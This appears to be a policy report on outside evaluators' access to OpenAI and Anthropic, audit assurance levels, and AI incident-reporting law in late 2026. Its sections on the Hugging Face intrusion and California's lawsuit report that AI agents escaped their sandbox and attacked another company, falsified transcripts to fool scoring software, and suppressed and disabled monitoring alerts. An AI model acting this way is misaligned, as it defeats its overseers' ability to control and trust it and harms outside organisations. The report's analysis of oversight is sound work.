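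Apollo is one of the evaluators that can speak to OpenAI employees, but the rules make private warnings difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about management would in effect have to tell management first. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and can ask it to confirm things they have learned informally.

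OpenAI's recent dismissals may make employees even more cautious. That autumn it fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

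The researchers have said that OpenAI was already retreating from its promise of access. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in what they could see. Altman had promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He wrote that nobody had a good answer.

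Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were justified. A company must be able to punish someone who leaks secrets, and people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly. Either way, the dismissals give employees who aren't sure what OpenAI permits a strong reason to say nothing to evaluators. Clear written rules on what staff may tell evaluators, with a promise not to punish anyone who follows them, would reduce the fear of speaking.

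### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised in September. Their best evidence is a statement by Transluce, one of the evaluators, that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Von Arx pointed out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

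METR's assignment is also narrower than it wanted. In October it had proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is "less expansive".

OpenAI has defended the programme but hasn't claimed that it matches the promise. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi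 notes that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge.

The critics are right about the wording. Ordinary employees don't need approval for each colleague they talk to, and most don't leave after six weeks. OpenAI's defence is better as an explanation of why it started small. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a follow-up in early 2027, with broader access to models and information about how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release them. If the follow-up happens on those terms, the November agreements will look more like a first step than a retreat.

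Anthropic doesn't give METR all the access an employee has either, since METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic compares METR's access to that of its own risk assessors, and METR can hold the company to that standard by pointing out when the assessors can open a document that METR can't.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes levels of audit that can be used to compare the two arrangements. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep and secure access to non-public information. An evaluator who only measures a model's capabilities hasn't carried out an audit under this definition.

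An audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It should examine the company as a whole, because even a model the company never releases can cause harm. Auditors should choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Their conclusions should expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days.

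The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support. The last column gives examples of conclusions an auditor might reach.

| Level | How the auditors work | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test particular systems for weeks, relying heavily on information from the company | "This model showed no dangerous ability in our tests, assuming the company described it correctly" |
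| AAL-2 | Spend months with internal records and staff, and look at the whole company | "The company followed its safety policy in the records we sampled" |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company continuously for years | "The company kept following its policy throughout, unless it deceived us very skilfully" |
| AAL-4 | Add surprise inspections and physical checks of chips | "The company is not hiding anything that would change our conclusions" |

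Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best that existed when they wrote, as the minimum for frontier AI. They think the leading developers should soon move up to AAL-2.

METR's work at Anthropic is probably near the bottom of AAL-2. Its team can see internal records, talk to staff and publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. But six people are unlikely to cover all four kinds of risk, and METR specialises in what AI systems can do on their own. SecureBio covers some of the misuse risk, but it has less access and is subject to Anthropic's veto.

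OpenAI's agreements are mostly at AAL-1, although they provide some material that an AAL-2 auditor would want. Apollo will see training data and models saved partway through training, which few outsiders have ever seen. But four narrow studies can't replace an examination of the whole company. As thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI released a model despite a bad test result, for instance, each evaluator could do its job well without discovering this.

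The scale measures how confident the auditors can be, but their readers may have much less reason for confidence. METR had unusually deep access for its study of Anthropic's research, but said that, after the redactions, the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full version of an audit to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could tell readers whether to trust an auditor's judgement when they can't see the evidence.

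### Findings so far

By late November 2026, neither company's embedded programme appeared to have produced a public report. METR's two November publications on Anthropic came from work that began before Anthropic's programme, and McCandlish described it as separate. They still show what deep access can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It based this judgement partly on internal data Anthropic had shared.

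The first results from inside OpenAI are likely in 2027. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run until mid-March if it began when Apollo announced it. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone would notice subversion. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

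## Legal duties to report incidents and to tell the truth

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. Several laws now require the largest AI developers to hand over information, but these laws cover only a narrow set of incidents, and most of the information goes to governments that keep it confidential.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties, and all of its fines, apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

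A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception don't count.

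A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

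The company has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office will send the legislature an annual summary with identifying details removed. Since only a few companies train models this large, a summary might show that there were three incidents but not whether one company had all three.

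Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used in-house, normally every three months. These summaries are also confidential, but the public gets a report with each new model, including a summary of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could later compare it with the published one.

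### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Much the same companies | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
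| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What the public sees | Annual summary without names | Annual report by the office | Usually nothing |
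| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

None of these reporting duties gives outsiders a way to check whether a company has reported everything. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but doesn't require an independent audit. In 2026, California passed laws on auditing, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028.

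### GTG-1002 under each law

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a useful test of these laws. It was serious, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

The campaign took place before SB 53 came into force. Even if the law had applied, Anthropic would almost certainly not have had to report it. Nobody stole Claude's weights or lost control of the model, nobody is known to have been hurt, and Claude did not deceive Anthropic, although the attackers deceived Claude. Only the second part of the definition remains, and the campaign did not meet two of its requirements. The damage would have had to exceed $1 billion, and even losses of $30 million at each of the roughly 30 targets would have totaled only about $900 million. The attack would also have had to run without meaningful human oversight, but people approved each escalation.

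Whether the attack meets the legal definition therefore depends partly on how much the attackers left to Claude, which is also what is disputed about Anthropic's headline figure. A company that describes an attack as nearly autonomous makes it sound more newsworthy but also brings it closer to that definition.

New York's final definition leads to the same answer. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 was broader, and included unauthorised use of a model if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The campaign might have met that test, because by Anthropic's own account it showed that attackers could now automate most of an intrusion.

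The EU's law was already in force, and its definition is the broadest of the three. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing Europeans' personal data could count as such a breach. But Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in Europe.

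| | In force in September 2025? | Would Anthropic have had to report it? | Would the public have learned of it from the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| New York | No | Probably not | No |
| European Union | Yes | Possibly, depending on the victims and the data taken | Probably not |

The public learned more about the campaign from Anthropic's voluntary report, despite its gaps, than it would have from any of these laws. A duty to report could still help the authorities. With a 15-day deadline and a broader definition of reportable incidents, California would have known about the campaign by early October, about six weeks before the public.

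### The Hugging Face intrusion under California's definition

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It added that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The exclusion applies only to the fourth part of the definition, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was instead testing how well its models could hack.

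KQED was right about the first three parts, since nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. The fourth is less clear. Outside investigators later found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and tried to fool the software that scored them, which KQED could not have known in July. A prosecutor could argue that this deception was aimed at the developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that a test scorer isn't a monitoring system, or that a few small forgeries don't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

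A later case may fit the fourth part better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives the state's account that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were doing work for the company rather than taking a test, but the fit would also depend on whether they had to deceive anyone to do this.

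OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the July attack, according to KQED. If it also filed a report under SB 53, the public has no right to see that report. People outside the government therefore can't check whether companies are obeying the law or how officials interpret the definition.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a researcher who catches a false claim can report it but can't sue the company over it under this law.

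The ban covers a company's statement that its model gives little help with biological weapons. It covers a claim to have reached AGI or a favorable benchmark score only if the company uses the claim or score as evidence about catastrophic risk.

It also doesn't apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. This exception could matter in a case like Anthropic's, where the company listed its biological safeguards among its successes before disclosing the gap on its contractors' platforms. Anyone challenging the earlier statement would have to argue that Anthropic knew about the gap or had been unreasonable not to check. Anthropic's account suggests an honest mistake. The exception is sensible, because without it companies would have a reason to say as little as possible about their safeguards.

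A large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. "We will test for biological risk" is much easier to obey than "we will stop if people using the model score twice as high as people without it". Companies can also change their frameworks, and they still choose their own thresholds. If a change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes changes to a threshold easier to notice.

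### Employees who speak up

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

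An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that speaking up probably contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have treated the employee the same way anyway.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but a sales engineer who sees a misleading slide probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff.

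This part of SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers or colleagues with authority to investigate, not to journalists or outside evaluators. An OpenAI employee who privately warned Apollo Research about a faulty monitor would therefore get no protection from it, even though Apollo might understand the warning better than a state official would.

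### Forecasts and statements of fact

Older laws on honesty in business cover more of what AI companies say. In the United States, consumer protection law forbids misleading customers about things that matter to their decisions, and securities law forbids misleading investors. Both treat a forecast differently from a statement of present fact.

| Statement | Kind | What a challenger would have to show |
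|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic) | Forecast | Anthropic didn't believe it, or left out facts that made it misleading |
| Astra is the "world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI) | Partly sales talk | Reasonable customers would take it as a factual claim, and it was false |
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Present fact | The company's records show a substantially lower share |

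A forecast isn't false just because it doesn't come true. Under the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare*, a case about a company's statements to investors, an opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know.

Suppose a chief executive tells investors, "We expect AGI within two years, and our latest model already does half our research." If the company's internal forecast puts the chance of AGI by then at 10%, a court could find that the executive didn't believe the prediction, but proving this requires the forecast. The claim about research is simpler, because it is false if the model does a tenth of the research, whatever the executive believed. The company could still argue about how to count research, as Anthropic could about code.

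Congress gave forecasts extra legal protection in 1995. A public company is generally safe from private lawsuits over a forecast if it labels the forecast as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without such warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The 1995 protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Courts may still excuse a forecast made for such a sale if its warnings are specific enough, but that protection is less certain.

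The law is strictest about the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. If it contains a false statement of an important fact, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. As Anthropic and OpenAI approach share sales, outsiders will be able to compare their filings with earlier claims. If a post on X said "pretty much 100%" of the code and the filing said "a majority", the filing would be better evidence of what the company's lawyers think it can defend. A claim's absence from the filing would be weaker evidence, since companies leave things out for many reasons.

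### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies. The investigation covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reported the next day that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

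In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The agency confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to an unnamed source quoted by Axios and cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If that is right, the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with their own records.

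But the FTC investigates in private and may never publish what it finds. It also focuses on consumers, so a boast about AGI that didn't affect what anyone bought would be hard to bring under its authority.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its model testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. No court has ruled on its allegations.

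The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. It claims these statements were misleading because OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

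OpenAI's August report supports part of this, since it describes warning signs before the attack. To find that OpenAI misled anyone, the court would also have to compare the company's exact assurances with what it knew when it made them.

At least one detail in the complaint is disputable. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's timeline, its staff found the stolen credentials through an internal alert before they asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

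OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is given without the total number of tests, and "lost control" could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company.

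Bonta brought two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the intrusion to have met SB 53's definition of an incident.

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

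OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. That might help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than the industry norm, but it doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

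The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. If that is accurate, even a subpoena doesn't guarantee quick access to a company's records. The lawsuit may produce more evidence, because a court can order a party to hand over documents and its staff to testify under oath. But the parties could settle before any of that evidence becomes public.

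The suit could discourage disclosure, since OpenAI's own report helps the state's case. But a rule that companies can't be sued over anything they admit would let them escape responsibility by publishing first. A court could discourage disclosure less by imposing a smaller penalty on companies that disclose promptly.

Other governments have sued OpenAI over its public products. The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. British Columbia's case is closer to misuse reporting. The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

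### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

At the White House on 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ABC News reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary and that President Trump said it was "morally" binding. The accord has no legal penalty of its own, so a company that never appointed an auditor would face criticism but no fine under it.

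A company's public promise could have some legal effect. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as a possible deception. If a company advertised that an outside auditor checks its models when none does, the agency could act. A promise to have "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce because nobody can say exactly when a company has broken it.

Congress is considering binding rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July with bipartisan support. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits. The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle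 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under that draft, licensed auditors would check each company every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million a day for each violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a company $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California.

The draft used California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, 50 people or $1 billion. Unless Congress requires reports of a broader range of incidents, a campaign like GTG-1002 could go unreported under federal law too.

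The bill had not received a committee hearing by mid-September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the package's separate bills could be combined for a floor vote in December.

The dispute most likely to delay it is over state law. The June draft would block states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The office of Lori Trahan, the Democrat who released the draft with Obernolte, says federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. General consumer protection laws would still apply. California could lose SB 53 and its confidential incident reports but keep the kind of law it is using to sue OpenAI. However, OpenAI could argue that a suit over how it tests unreleased models is an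 attempt to regulate how it builds them.
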